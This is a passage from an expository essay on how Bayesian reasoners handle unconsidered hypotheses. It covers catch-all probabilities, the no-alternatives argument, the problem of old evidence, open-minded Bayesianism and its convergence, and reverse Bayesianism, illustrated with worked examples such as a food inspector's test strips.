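Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know the probability that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. They can estimate this without knowing anything about the species they haven't seen. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

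Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and four of the species are represented by a single specimen. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 4/100. To see why, imagine removing one butterfly at random and treating it as the next catch. It would belong to a species missing from the other 99 only if it were one of the four single specimens. If every species had turned up many times, the estimate would be close to zero.

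Bayesians have their own rule for predicting observations when nobody has a complete list of the possible kinds. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed it in 1838 but didn't justify it. The statistician Sandy Zabell did so in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), using work by J. F. C. Kingman. In a simple form of the rule, the probability that the next observation belongs to a new kind is θ ÷ (n + θ), where n is the number of observations so far and θ is larger if the observer expects more variety. If θ is 5, the probability is 1/3 after ten observations and about 5% after 100. This catch-all therefore has a definite probability, which falls at a definite rate as observations accumulate.

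The justification assumes that only the number of times each kind has turned up matters, not the order of the observations or the names of the species. This is plausible for butterflies in a field, and roughly so for patients arriving at a clinic. If 30 of a clinic's last 1,000 patients each had a disease that no other patient in the group had, the next patient has about a 3% chance of having one that is new to the clinic. Most of those diseases will already be in medical textbooks, though, so the figure is a poor guide to the chance of seeing a disease that is new to medicine.

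Scientific theories fit these assumptions badly. Their order matters a great deal, since scientists tend to find the obvious theories early and design later ones to fix the faults of those before them. A naturalist can tell when she has caught a new species of butterfly, but a physicist who proposes a theory does not know whether it is true. A list of proposed theories is therefore a sample of proposals, most of which may be false. There is also no obvious way to count repeats, since scientists don't keep discovering the same theory as collectors keep catching common butterflies.

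Whole scientific questions might make better units. One could ask how often the theory that scientists later accepted was among those they had considered when they first settled the question. Stanford's history of heredity provides three cases in which it was not, but he chose them to support his argument. A fair estimate would need a sample chosen without knowledge of the outcome. Even then, it would be an estimate for past science, and a question that scientists settled in 1900 may differ from one they can't settle today.

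### What a failed search is worth

String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, and its distinctive effects lie far beyond the energies that any existing experiment can reach. Physicists who defend it often say that nobody has found another theory that does the same job. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that, under fairly weak conditions, the failure to find a rival counts as evidence for such a theory.

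They use four variables. T is the statement that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. F is the statement that scientists have looked hard for an alternative and not found one. Y is the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anybody has thought of them. D is the difficulty of the problem, which includes limits on scientists' skill and resources. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. Changing one constant does not produce a new theory.

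F bears on T only indirectly, through Y, because the theory implies nothing about whether people looking for rivals will succeed. A failed search suggests that there are few alternatives, and if there are few, scientists are more likely to have found the adequate one. The proof assumes the following.

1. If one already knew the number of alternatives, the failed search would reveal nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
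2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. A search is no more likely to fail when there are more alternatives, and no less likely to fail when the problem is harder.
4. The theory is no more likely to be adequate when there are more alternatives.
5. The number of alternatives is uncertain, and for at least two of its possible values, the larger makes a failed search less likely and also makes the theory less likely to be adequate.

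To prove the theorem, Dawid and colleagues compare the probability that T and F are both true with the product of their separate probabilities. If the first is larger, F confirms T. The difference between them is a sum with terms for each pair of possible numbers of alternatives. Each term multiplies two amounts, how much more probable a failed search is given the smaller number than given the larger, and how much more probable the theory is. By assumptions 3 and 4, neither amount is ever negative, and by assumption 5 both are positive for at least one pair, so the sum is positive and F confirms T. The result still holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as the reasoner is not certain that there are.

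The theorem does not determine how much the theory's probability rises. Suppose physicists think it equally likely that their theory has no alternatives and that it has nine. Assume that exactly one of the available theories is adequate, and that scientists are equally likely to have found any of them. The theory's probability is then 1 if it has no alternatives and 0.1 if it has nine, which averages to 0.55. Assume also that if there are nine alternatives, a search for them fails 20% of the time when the problem is easy and 95% of the time when it is hard.

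| Physicists' view of the problem | Theory's probability before the search | After the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly easy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Equally likely to be easy or hard | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Certainly hard | 0.55 | 0.56 |

In the middle row, the failed search also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.5 to 0.62, a slightly larger proportional rise than the theory's. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that anyone making serious use of the argument must show that the failure supports the theory more than it supports the claim that the problem is too hard for current science, and that this is difficult to prove in general.

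Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, point to another weakness in the argument. It assumes that no one has proposed an alternative, and scientists may disagree about whether that is true. String theory's critics, for instance, regard some other approaches to quantum gravity as serious rivals. The argument also requires that scientists have really searched for alternatives, so Stanford's complaint that funders discourage unorthodox work would weaken it too.

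Dawid and colleagues propose estimating the number of alternatives to a theory from the record of similar theories. If a research programme has repeatedly made successful predictions, its theories probably had few alternatives, since scientists choosing among many would usually have picked a wrong one. Physicists can then expect the same of the programme's next theory. The Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass, is a favourable case. From the 1980s, particle physicists strongly believed that nothing else could account for the data, and experimenters found the Higgs particle in 2012. But Dawid and colleagues describe the proposal only informally, and applying it to string theory assumes that string theory resembles theories that experiments could test.

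### Unknown alternatives to supersymmetry

In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) assign probabilities to unknown alternatives to low-energy supersymmetry. Supersymmetry implies that every known kind of particle has a partner, and the low-energy version implies that some partners are light enough for experiments to detect. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find them, but it has not.

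The model has four basic hypotheses: supersymmetry, a grand unified theory in which three of the forces of nature are aspects of a single force, both, or neither. These cover every possibility, so the model can't include a separate catch-all. Dawid and Wells instead add a term for each important observation, giving the probability that some other theory explains it. For example, the strengths of the three forces would become nearly equal at very high energies if supersymmetry were true. A grand unified theory with supersymmetry predicts this. No one has proposed another explanation, and the added term is the probability that one exists anyway.

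These terms limit how much any observation can support a theory. Dawid and Wells estimate that unrelated forces would match in this way about one time in 1,000, so a theory that predicts the match would seem to gain a factor of 1,000. But if there is a 2.5% chance that an unknown theory explains the match, its probability without unification is 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.001, or about 0.026, and the gain falls to a factor of about 38. Making the coincidence a million times less likely would raise the factor only to about 40, because the 0.025 would remain.

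Dawid and Wells run the calculation for physicists with different attitudes. They give an unsupported new theory a prior of 2.5%, judging that about one in 40 equally promising theories turns out to work. They then raise the prior for supersymmetry because of its mathematical appeal and the astronomical evidence for dark matter, which it could help to explain.

| Physicist | Prior for low-energy supersymmetry | Chance that an unknown theory explains the match | Probability before the collider results | Probability after them |
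|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Pessimist | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The optimist and the neutral physicist start with the same priors for supersymmetry and for unification. The whole gap between 0.82 and 0.69 comes from the different probabilities they give to alternative explanations. The collider's failure to find partner particles lowers everyone's confidence, but its finding that the Higgs particle is fairly light, as supersymmetry implies, offsets part of the drop. For the pessimist, the two results almost cancel.

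The model is clearly better than leaving out unknown alternatives, but its high probabilities depend on treating those alternatives as independent. The neutral physicist gives a 2.5% chance to an unknown explanation of the matching forces, and another 2.5% to an unknown explanation of why the known particles fit neatly into the groups that unification requires. The model multiplies these to get a chance of only about 0.06% that unknown theories explain both. But a single unknown theory might explain both, as unification does.

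A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter for a unified theory that has a prior of 0.05 and predicts both observations. Dawid and Wells put the chance that the particles fit these groups by accident at 3.2%. If the unknown explanations for the two observations are independent, the observations raise the theory's probability to about 0.97. If there is instead a 2.5% chance that one unknown theory explains both, they raise it to only about 0.68.

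### How well people judge what a list leaves out

Most people who need a figure for the catch-all have to rely on their own judgement. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested such judgements with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to set out the ways a system can fail. Their tree showed reasons a car might not start. The full version had six branches for particular kinds of fault and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

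Other participants saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three of the six named branches. Anyone who noticed the omission should have added the percentages for those branches to "all other problems".

| Cause | Full tree | Tree without starting, ignition and mischief | Tree without battery, fuel and other engine faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | removed |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 36% |
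| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 34% |
| Other engine faults | 8% | 12% | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5% | removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 8% | 47% | 61% |

When starting faults, ignition faults and mischief were removed from the tree, the probability given to "all other problems" should have risen about sixfold, but it less than doubled. Participants gave most of the removed branches' probability to the branches that were still listed. Asking people to think about what the tree left out helped only partly, and professional car mechanics made the same mistake.

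Part of the shift may be reasonable. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people interpret the remaining categories more broadly when some are removed, for example by counting some ignition faults as battery faults. But the same underestimate appears where categories are harder to reinterpret. In 1995 Donald Redelmeier and colleagues gave doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. One group judged the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which received 50% on average. For another group, the list included three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" together received 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

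Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had offered an explanation in 1994, called support theory. Under this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a degree of support that depends on what it brings to mind. The judged probability of one description against another is its support divided by the total support of both. Spelling out what a description includes usually increases its support. In one of their studies, participants put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

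Support theory implies that people will usually give a catch-all too little probability, because it doesn't spell out the possibilities it covers. Listing a few of them to correct this can lower the estimate further if the examples are unusual. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual causes of death, followed by "or any other" natural cause, made people judge the whole category less probable than when they saw no examples. A doctor who tries to allow for unrecognised diseases by thinking of a few very obscure ones could therefore end up with a lower probability than she started with.

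## Adding a hypothesis after the evidence is in

However much probability a reasoner sets aside for "none of the above", someone eventually formulates one of the missing hypotheses, and she has to add it to the others. This often happens because the evidence already looks odd. Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food safety inspector who visits a restaurant anonymously, orders five dishes and tests each for salmonella with a strip. She assumes that the strips never err and that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the legal precautions and a 20% chance otherwise. All five strips turn positive.

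The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, for a safe kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for an unsafe one. If the inspector started with a probability of 0.5 for each, her odds that the kitchen is unsafe should now be 3.2 million to one. But five infected dishes out of five would be very surprising even in an unsafe kitchen. She then realizes that the strips may be contaminated, in which case they would turn positive whatever was in the food.

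She should surely take the possibility of contaminated strips seriously without ordering a sixth dish, but conditionalisation doesn't allow it. She gave all her probability to two hypotheses on which the strips work, so the hypothesis that they are contaminated has a probability of zero, however many dishes she tests. She could have avoided this by giving every coherent hypothesis some probability from the start. But Greco (2025) argues in *Humility and Complexity* that this is feasible only for an ideal reasoner who knows every logical truth.

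The inspector faces two problems: how a hypothesis outside her list can get a probability at all (the problem of new theories), and how results she already knows can support it (the problem of old evidence).

### Mercury's orbit

Philosophers have written much more about old evidence. Clark Glymour raised the problem in 1980, in a chapter called "Why I am not a Bayesian". One of his examples was the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun. Astronomers had known since 1859 that it moves slightly faster than Newton's theory implies, and the excess is about 43 seconds of arc a century. In November 1915 Albert Einstein found that his general theory of relativity accounted for the excess, and he used this as an argument for the theory.

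In 1915 the excess, E, was an established fact, so a Bayesian physicist would have given it a probability of 1. Anything that is already certain is also certain given a new theory T, so the likelihood was 1 too. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) ÷ P(E) = P(T) × 1 ÷ 1 = P(T)

The posterior equals the prior, so the orbit of Mercury did not confirm general relativity. By the same calculation, centuries of astronomical records did not confirm Copernicus's theory, and Kepler's laws did not confirm Newton's.

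One reply is that the evidence would have raised the theory's probability if the physicist hadn't already known it. The philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, accepts some version of this to explain why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence today. But what Einstein would have believed in other circumstances doesn't explain why his confidence actually rose in 1915.

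Garber answers that Einstein learned something new in 1915, namely that his theory implied the old fact. A logically omniscient reasoner could never learn this, because she would see everything a theory implies as soon as she considered it. Garber therefore gives up part of that idealisation. He suggests thinking of Bayesian reasoning as a pocket calculator for one problem at a time, rather than as a robot scientist that knows everything. The statement "the theory implies the old fact" can then have a probability between 0 and 1. He requires only that anyone certain of both the theory and the implication also be certain of the fact.

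He gives a numerical example in which the old fact has a probability of 1 throughout.

| | Theory true | Theory false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory implies the old fact | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Theory does not imply it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the scientist discovers the implication, she strikes out the second row and rescales the first so that its probabilities sum to 1. The theory's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75.

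The rise depends on the numbers Garber chose. If the theory's truth and the implication had been independent, the first cell would have been 0.16 and the theory's probability would have stayed at 0.4. Garber proves that a coherent reasoner can have probabilities like those in the table, but he leaves it to historical research to show that Einstein or Newton did. Glymour knew of the proposal before he published his criticism. He agreed that the discovery of a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but thought the resulting change in someone's degree of belief was the least interesting thing about it.

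*Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2017) argues that answers like Garber's fail for theories that make the old evidence probable without implying it. Eva and Hartmann, in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, propose that a theory gains support when scientists become more confident that nothing else could account for the known facts. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger’s “A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence”*, criticises an attempt to combine Garber's idea with the supposition that scientists don't yet know the old evidence.

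Some authors think there was never a problem. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) points out that Bayesians typically compare two or more hypotheses, whereas Glymour considered only one. On this view, Mercury's orbit supports relativity because relativity makes the 43 seconds much more probable than Newton's theory does. The inspector already reasons this way when she calculates 0.2⁵, the probability of five positive strips if the kitchen is unsafe, even though she has already seen the strips.

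This is probably the best answer to Glymour's calculation, but it only works for a theory that already has a prior. Garber's calculation has the same limitation, since the scientist in his table gives her theory a probability of 0.4 before she discovers what it implies. Neither explains how a hypothesis that nobody had considered gets its first probability, which is the inspector's difficulty.

### Three ways to admit a new hypothesis

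Wenmackers and Romeijn propose open-minded Bayesianism, an extension of Bayesian confirmation theory. It keeps conditionalisation and adds a second rule for when someone formulates a new hypothesis. They give three versions, which differ in how the reasoner treats the catch-all.

The vocal version is the one, described earlier, in which the catch-all's prior τ and likelihood x are both unknown. Suppose there are N explicit hypotheses. Let pᵢ be the prior that hypothesis i would have if one of them had to be true, and let Lᵢ be its likelihood. Its posterior is then

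(1 − τ)pᵢLᵢ ÷ [(1 − τ)(p₁L₁ + … + pₙLₙ) + τx]

The reasoner can't work this out. When a new hypothesis arrives, she takes its prior out of τ, as in Earman's reservoir, and recalculates as if the hypothesis had been on her list from the beginning. If its share of the longer list is q, the share of each older hypothesis falls from pᵢ to (1 − q)pᵢ. The ratios between the older hypotheses therefore stay as they were. If the new hypothesis has likelihood L, then

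P(new | E) ÷ P(Hᵢ | E) = qL ÷ [(1 − q)pᵢLᵢ]

Neither τ nor x appears in this ratio, so she can calculate it.

In the silent version, the reasoner doesn't mention the catch-all. All her probabilities are conditional on one of the explicit hypotheses being true. When she adds a new hypothesis, she chooses its posterior r directly and multiplies the posteriors of the others by 1 − r. This is simpler, but r doesn't have to reflect how well the new hypothesis fits the evidence, and Wenmackers and Romeijn think the method allows too much freedom.

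They prefer a hybrid in which the reasoner uses the silent version until somebody proposes a new hypothesis. She then switches to the vocal version, gives the hypothesis a prior after the fact, calculates its posterior from all the evidence so far, and returns to the silent version. They compare the silent periods to what Kuhn called normal science and the vocal moments to scientific revolutions.

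The inspector now gives all three hypotheses a prior of 1/3, so only the likelihoods matter. Contaminated strips turn positive every time, so the contamination hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, which is 3,125 times the unsafe-kitchen hypothesis's likelihood of 0.00032. Given that one of the three hypotheses is true, the posterior probability that the strips are contaminated is 0.9997.

She also has to describe her evidence as five positive strips, which is what she saw, rather than five infected dishes, which is how she interpreted it. Five infected dishes are not evidence for contaminated strips. If she had written down only her interpretation, she would have lost the information she now needs.

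The same five strips now count against the hypothesis they had seemed to establish. They raised the probability of an unsafe kitchen from 0.5 to almost 1 when there were two hypotheses, but lower it from 0.33 to 0.0003 when there are three. This happens because the added hypothesis predicts the five positive strips well, which makes them much more probable overall.

### Choosing a prior after the fact

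The figure of 3,125 to 1 depends on equal priors, which are hard to defend here because few inspectors would think contaminated strips are as common as unsafe kitchens. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates or other objective information to set a prior retrospectively, since nobody can unlearn evidence. The inspector might ask the manufacturer how often its batches are contaminated.

| Prior of contaminated strips, compared with that of an unsafe kitchen | Posterior odds against an unsafe kitchen | Posterior of contaminated strips |
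|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3,125 to 1 | 0.9997 |
| 100 times smaller | 31 to 1 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 times smaller | 3.1 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 times smaller | 0.31 to 1 | 0.24 |

A prior a thousand times smaller leaves odds of only about 3 to 1 for the new hypothesis. It is still the most probable of the three, but the inspector shouldn't dismiss her concerns about the kitchen. She could dip another strip in sterile water. A working strip would stay negative and a contaminated one would turn positive, so this test would settle the question if her present list of hypotheses is complete.

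Her figures could change again if she thought of another hypothesis. She has assumed that infections in different dishes are independent, and Wenmackers and Romeijn note that the catch-all should be wide enough to let her question this assumption too. Suppose some unsafe kitchens put the same sauce on every dish, and the sauce is infected a fifth of the time. Five positive strips then have a likelihood of 0.2. If this hypothesis has the same prior as the original unsafe kitchen, and contaminated strips have a prior a thousand times smaller, the sauce hypothesis gets a posterior of 99% and contaminated strips fall from 76% to 0.5%.

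Bayesians often recalculate as if a new hypothesis had always been on the list. The entry *problem of old evidence* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, calls this the typical way to resolve Glymour's problem. It works well for the inspector, but it is risky when people design hypotheses to fit data they have already seen.

### Merging with the truth

According to *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025), the requirement that a reasoner's beliefs converge to the truth dates to 1963, when Carnap and the statistician David Freedman each proposed a version of it. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) ask whether open-minded reasoners, who can add new hypotheses along the way, still converge.

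They use a notion called merger. Suppose a reasoner watches a sequence of 0s and 1s, and H* is the hypothesis that truly describes how the sequence arises. She merges with the truth if the gap

| P(next is 1 | data so far) − H*(next is 1 | data so far) |

shrinks to zero as the data accumulate, with a probability of 1 according to H*. This is weak merger, which concerns only the next observation. Strong merger requires the same for every statement about the future, including statements about the infinite long run. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 which implies that an ordinary Bayesian with a grain of truth merges strongly. The probability of 1 in this theorem comes from the true hypothesis and not from the reasoner's own prior, so it is not the self-assurance that Belot criticised.

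An open-minded reasoner might not have the truth on her list of hypotheses at first. Once somebody formulates it and she adds it, she would like the ordinary guarantee to hold. It does if she adds only finitely many hypotheses afterwards, because after the last one she is an ordinary Bayesian with a grain of truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that all three versions can fail if new hypotheses never stop arriving.

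In one of their examples, the true hypothesis gives a 1 a probability of 0.9 every time, like a coin biased towards heads. The reasoner has this hypothesis on her list, but someone repeatedly proposes a new one on which the next toss is certain to be tails. In the silent version, she may give each new hypothesis a posterior of 0.2. Even if all her remaining probability is on the truth, she then gives tails a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, when it should be 0.1. Nine times out of ten the coin lands heads and refutes the new hypothesis, but then another arrives, so her predictions never converge to the true probability.

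Even if she gives each new hypothesis a prior and calculates its posterior from the old data, she can get any posterior she likes by choosing a suitable prior, provided the likelihood isn't zero. If people tailor the new hypotheses to past tosses, even a tiny prior can produce a sizable posterior. Suppose the first ten tosses gave nine heads and one tail. The true hypothesis gives that exact sequence a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, while a hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce that sequence gives it a probability of 1. With a prior of 1/200, the tailored hypothesis gets a posterior of about 11%. After 100 tosses with 90 heads, a prior of 10⁻¹⁵ is enough for about the same posterior.

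A hypothesis like this overfits the data. It matches every detail of what has happened, including those due to chance, so it is no guide to what will happen next.

### Why a limited reservoir is not enough

The hybrid version seems safer because new hypotheses have to share the catch-all's prior, τ. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that this limits the reasoner only if τ has a definite value, even one she doesn't know. If τ is just a symbol, she can give new hypotheses as much prior probability as she likes. Sterkenburg and de Heide also prove that a definite value isn't enough to make the hybrid version safe.

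Their example uses a fair coin. In a simplified version, the reasoner gives the true hypothesis, that the coin is fair, a prior of 0.9 and the catch-all 0.1. After every ten tosses, somebody proposes the hypothesis that the coin was bound to land as it has so far, has a 90% chance of landing heads on the next toss, and is fair after that. The reasoner gives each new hypothesis half of the catch-all's remaining probability.

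The first new hypothesis gets a prior of 0.05 and has a likelihood of 1. The true hypothesis, that the coin is fair, has a prior of 0.9 but a likelihood of 1 in 1,024, so the product is about 0.0009. The new hypothesis therefore starts with a posterior of 98%. The second new hypothesis gets a prior of only 0.025, but by then ten more tosses have reduced the likelihoods of all the others by a factor of several hundred or more, so it starts with a posterior above 99%. The same happens every ten tosses, and each time she thinks that a fair coin has almost a 90% chance of landing heads.

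She fails because she violates the dominance inequality, from which Solomonoff's guarantee followed. The inequality requires her record, the product of the probabilities she gave to the tosses as they came, never to fall below a fixed fraction of the truth's. She violates it even though the truth keeps its prior of 0.9 throughout, which looks like a large grain of truth. A tailored hypothesis gets full credit for the first ten tosses, although nobody used it to predict them, and then spoils her prediction for the eleventh.

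Suppose the coin lands heads once and tails once after two of these spoiled predictions. Her record is multiplied by roughly 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the true hypothesis's record is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Heads and tails come up equally often in the long run, so her record eventually falls below any fraction, however small, of the true hypothesis's.

### Starting without credit for the past

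Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the hybrid version by changing the likelihood of each new hypothesis on past data. They set it equal to the probability that the reasoner herself gave to those data:

L = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × P(e₃ | e₁, e₂) × …

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the observations made before the hypothesis arrived, and each factor is the probability she gave at the time. The new hypothesis is then treated as having predicted these observations exactly as well as she did, so its posterior on arrival equals its prior.

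In the coin example, the first three new hypotheses now have posteriors of 5.3%, 2.6% and 1.3% when added. Her probabilities for heads on the affected tosses are 0.521, 0.510 and 0.505, and continue to approach 0.5.

The repair works because her record is the same as if every hypothesis had been on the list from the start, each making the same predictions as she did until somebody formulated it. Her record is therefore an ordinary sum of priors times likelihoods that includes the truth, so the dominance inequality holds again and she merges with the truth. This holds for any rule connecting the data to the hypotheses people propose, even a perverse one.

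The idea comes from a branch of machine learning in which a program combines the predictions of several forecasters, called experts. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) applies the idea to experts who join late. The program gives an absent expert a forecast that does not affect the combined forecast. The paper calls this the "abstention trick".

Sterkenburg and de Heide prove weak merger for their reasoner and conjecture, without proof, that she also merges strongly. They also describe a simpler repair, which limits the total posterior probability that the reasoner can ever give to new hypotheses on arrival. It restores weak merger too, but they regard it mainly as a technical device, because a fixed stock of posterior probability has no natural interpretation.

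### The cost of the repair

Under this repair, old evidence no longer confirms new theories. The inspector's original two hypotheses gave five positive strips an average probability of 0.00016, so the repair assigns that likelihood to the contaminated-strips hypothesis. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the posteriors are 1/3 for contaminated strips and 2/3 for an unsafe kitchen. Without the repair, they would be 0.9997 and 0.0003. To confirm the new hypothesis she has to order another dish, and if its strip is positive too, the probability of contaminated strips rises to 71%. If her prior for contaminated strips is a thousand times smaller than her prior for an unsafe kitchen, she needs five positive strips beyond the original five before contaminated strips become the more probable explanation.

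General relativity would have gained nothing from Mercury's orbit in 1915. Its probability would have started to rise only with new observations, such as Eddington's in 1919. Yet according to *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017), the known orbit is thought to be better evidence for the theory than the newly discovered bending of starlight.

Sterkenburg and de Heide defend the repair as a natural way to judge a hypothesis only from the time it is formulated. If a scientist designs a hypothesis to fit certain data, and perhaps chooses its prior with them in mind, counting the same data in its favour uses them twice. Garber agrees in this case, since he thinks a theory gains no credibility from accounting for a fact that its author built it to explain. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*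 also warns that scientists who derive a theory partly from old evidence may overestimate how probable the theory makes that evidence.

General relativity is a difficult case for this defence. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) notes that Einstein knew about Mercury's excess by 1907, well before he had the theory. But his final equations contained no number he could have adjusted to produce 43 seconds, so their agreement with the observations was a real achievement.

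The repair gives sensible results for tailored hypotheses, which have to share a prior, like the proposals about a trickster who fixed the tosses in advance. If the 1,024 hypotheses that somebody could tailor to ten tosses share the prior of 0.05 equally, the one that fits gets a posterior of about 5%, which is also what the repair gives it. The hypothesis that the strips are contaminated is different, because the inspector could have listed it before she ordered anything, as one of the few ordinary ways a test can go wrong. It would have deserved the same prior then, so ignoring the five strips she has already seen would waste good evidence.

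The failure of the hybrid version is also less alarming for her than for a reasoner who accepts tailored hypotheses forever, because she adds one or two and then stops. She still merges with the truth if it is on her list. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that scientists normally look for new hypotheses only when the existing ones fit the data badly. They suggest that a formal test of fit could determine when to admit one, but they leave open how this would affect the guarantee. The reasonable policy for now is to give a new hypothesis credit for old evidence when its prior has an independent basis, and to withhold credit when people can produce hypotheses to fit any result.

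### Mixing in new possibilities

Raidl (2020), in *Open-Minded Orthodox Bayesianism by Epsilon-Conditionalization*, deals with new possibilities without keeping a reservoir. The reasoner can give all her probability to the possibilities she knows. When evidence suggests others, she moves a small fraction ε of her probability to them, spreads it evenly and then conditionalises. If P is her old probability and U is the even spread over the new possibilities, she first adopts

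(1 − ε) × P + ε × U

and then applies the usual rule to the evidence.

If the inspector uses this method with ε = 0.001, the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated starts with a probability of 0.001, and the safe-kitchen and unsafe-kitchen hypotheses start with 0.4995 each. The five positive strips then raise the probability that the strips are contaminated to 86%. Old evidence counts in full, as it does in the hybrid version. But if she used the same ε for an endless series of new hypotheses, they could keep distorting her predictions.

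Raidl justifies the method as the smallest unbiased change to conditionalisation that allows a probability of zero to rise. How unbiased it is depends on how the reasoner divides up the new possibilities. If the inspector adds two hypotheses, contaminated strips and an infected sauce, each gets half of ε. If she separates contamination at the factory from contamination in her bag, contaminated strips get two thirds of ε. Raidl also considers replacing the even spread with one chosen for the particular case. The inspector could then use the manufacturer's records, but she would again be setting a prior after seeing the evidence.

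## How old beliefs should change when new possibilities appear

The inspector thought of contaminated strips because five positive results in a row looked odd. Most new possibilities arise in more ordinary ways, many without any new evidence, as when a friend mentions one or an idea occurs to someone. Philosophers and economists use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a new possibility. Conditionalisation does not cover it, because that rule applies only when a person learns the truth about something she had already considered. When a new possibility occurs to her, she still has to decide whether and how to change her existing probabilities.

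### Splitting possibilities and adding them

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone wondering what film her local cinema is showing tonight. She knows that it will be in French or German and assumes that it will be a thriller or a comedy, so she considers four possibilities. Then she remembers that her French and German are poor, and realises that her enjoyment will depend on whether the language is easy or difficult. Each of the four possibilities now splits in two, which they call refinement.

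Suppose instead that she realises the film might be a drama. She has to add a French drama and a German drama to her original four possibilities, which makes six. This is expansion, because the list of genres she thought was complete turned out not to be.

### Keeping the ratios fixed

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a single rule for both kinds of growth, which Richard Bradley later defended in philosophy. Let P be the person's probabilities before her awareness grows and P⁺ her probabilities afterwards. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that she had already considered, and both had a probability above zero, then

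P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B) = P(A) ÷ P(B)

Suppose that she starts by giving a thriller a probability of 0.4 and a comedy 0.6.

| | Before | After she thinks of language difficulty | After she thinks of drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.4 | 0.4 (easy 0.3, difficult 0.1) | 0.32 |
| Comedy | 0.6 | 0.6 (easy 0.2, difficult 0.4) | 0.48 |
| Drama | not considered | not considered | 0.2 |
| Thriller ÷ comedy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

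The rule fixes only the ratio in the last row. It doesn't determine how much probability she should give to drama, or how she should divide thrillers into easy and difficult ones. It also can't apply to the ratio between a possibility and its denial. "Not a thriller" used to mean a comedy and now covers dramas too, so keeping its ratio to "thriller" fixed as well would leave no probability for drama.

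The argument for reverse Bayesianism is that it is the counterpart of conditionalisation, which scales up the probabilities of the possibilities that survive the evidence and keeps their ratios fixed. Reverse Bayesianism does the same in reverse. The cinema-goer scales down her probabilities for thriller and comedy by the same factor to make room for drama. If she then learns that the film is not a drama, conditionalisation restores her original probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Bradley adds that finding one's categories too coarse is no reason to change one's mind about the categories themselves. Karni and Vierø argue in terms of choices that a person who becomes aware of new outcomes should rank her old bets as before, on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true.

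The rule works well for collectors. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies it to someone who meets a new kind of object, and De Morgan's rule for new species satisfies it. Suppose θ is 5 and a naturalist has caught six butterflies of one species and four of another. The probabilities for her next butterfly are 6/15 and 4/15 for the two known species and 5/15 for a new one. If she then catches a new species, the probabilities for the first two become 6/16 and 4/16, still in the ratio of 3 to 2.

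The rule also works for rival scientific theories, where Wenmackers and Romeijn used it to admit new hypotheses. Steele and Stefánsson accept that it may be right there, since the theories exclude one another, but they object to treating it as a general requirement of rationality.

### Where the ratios should change

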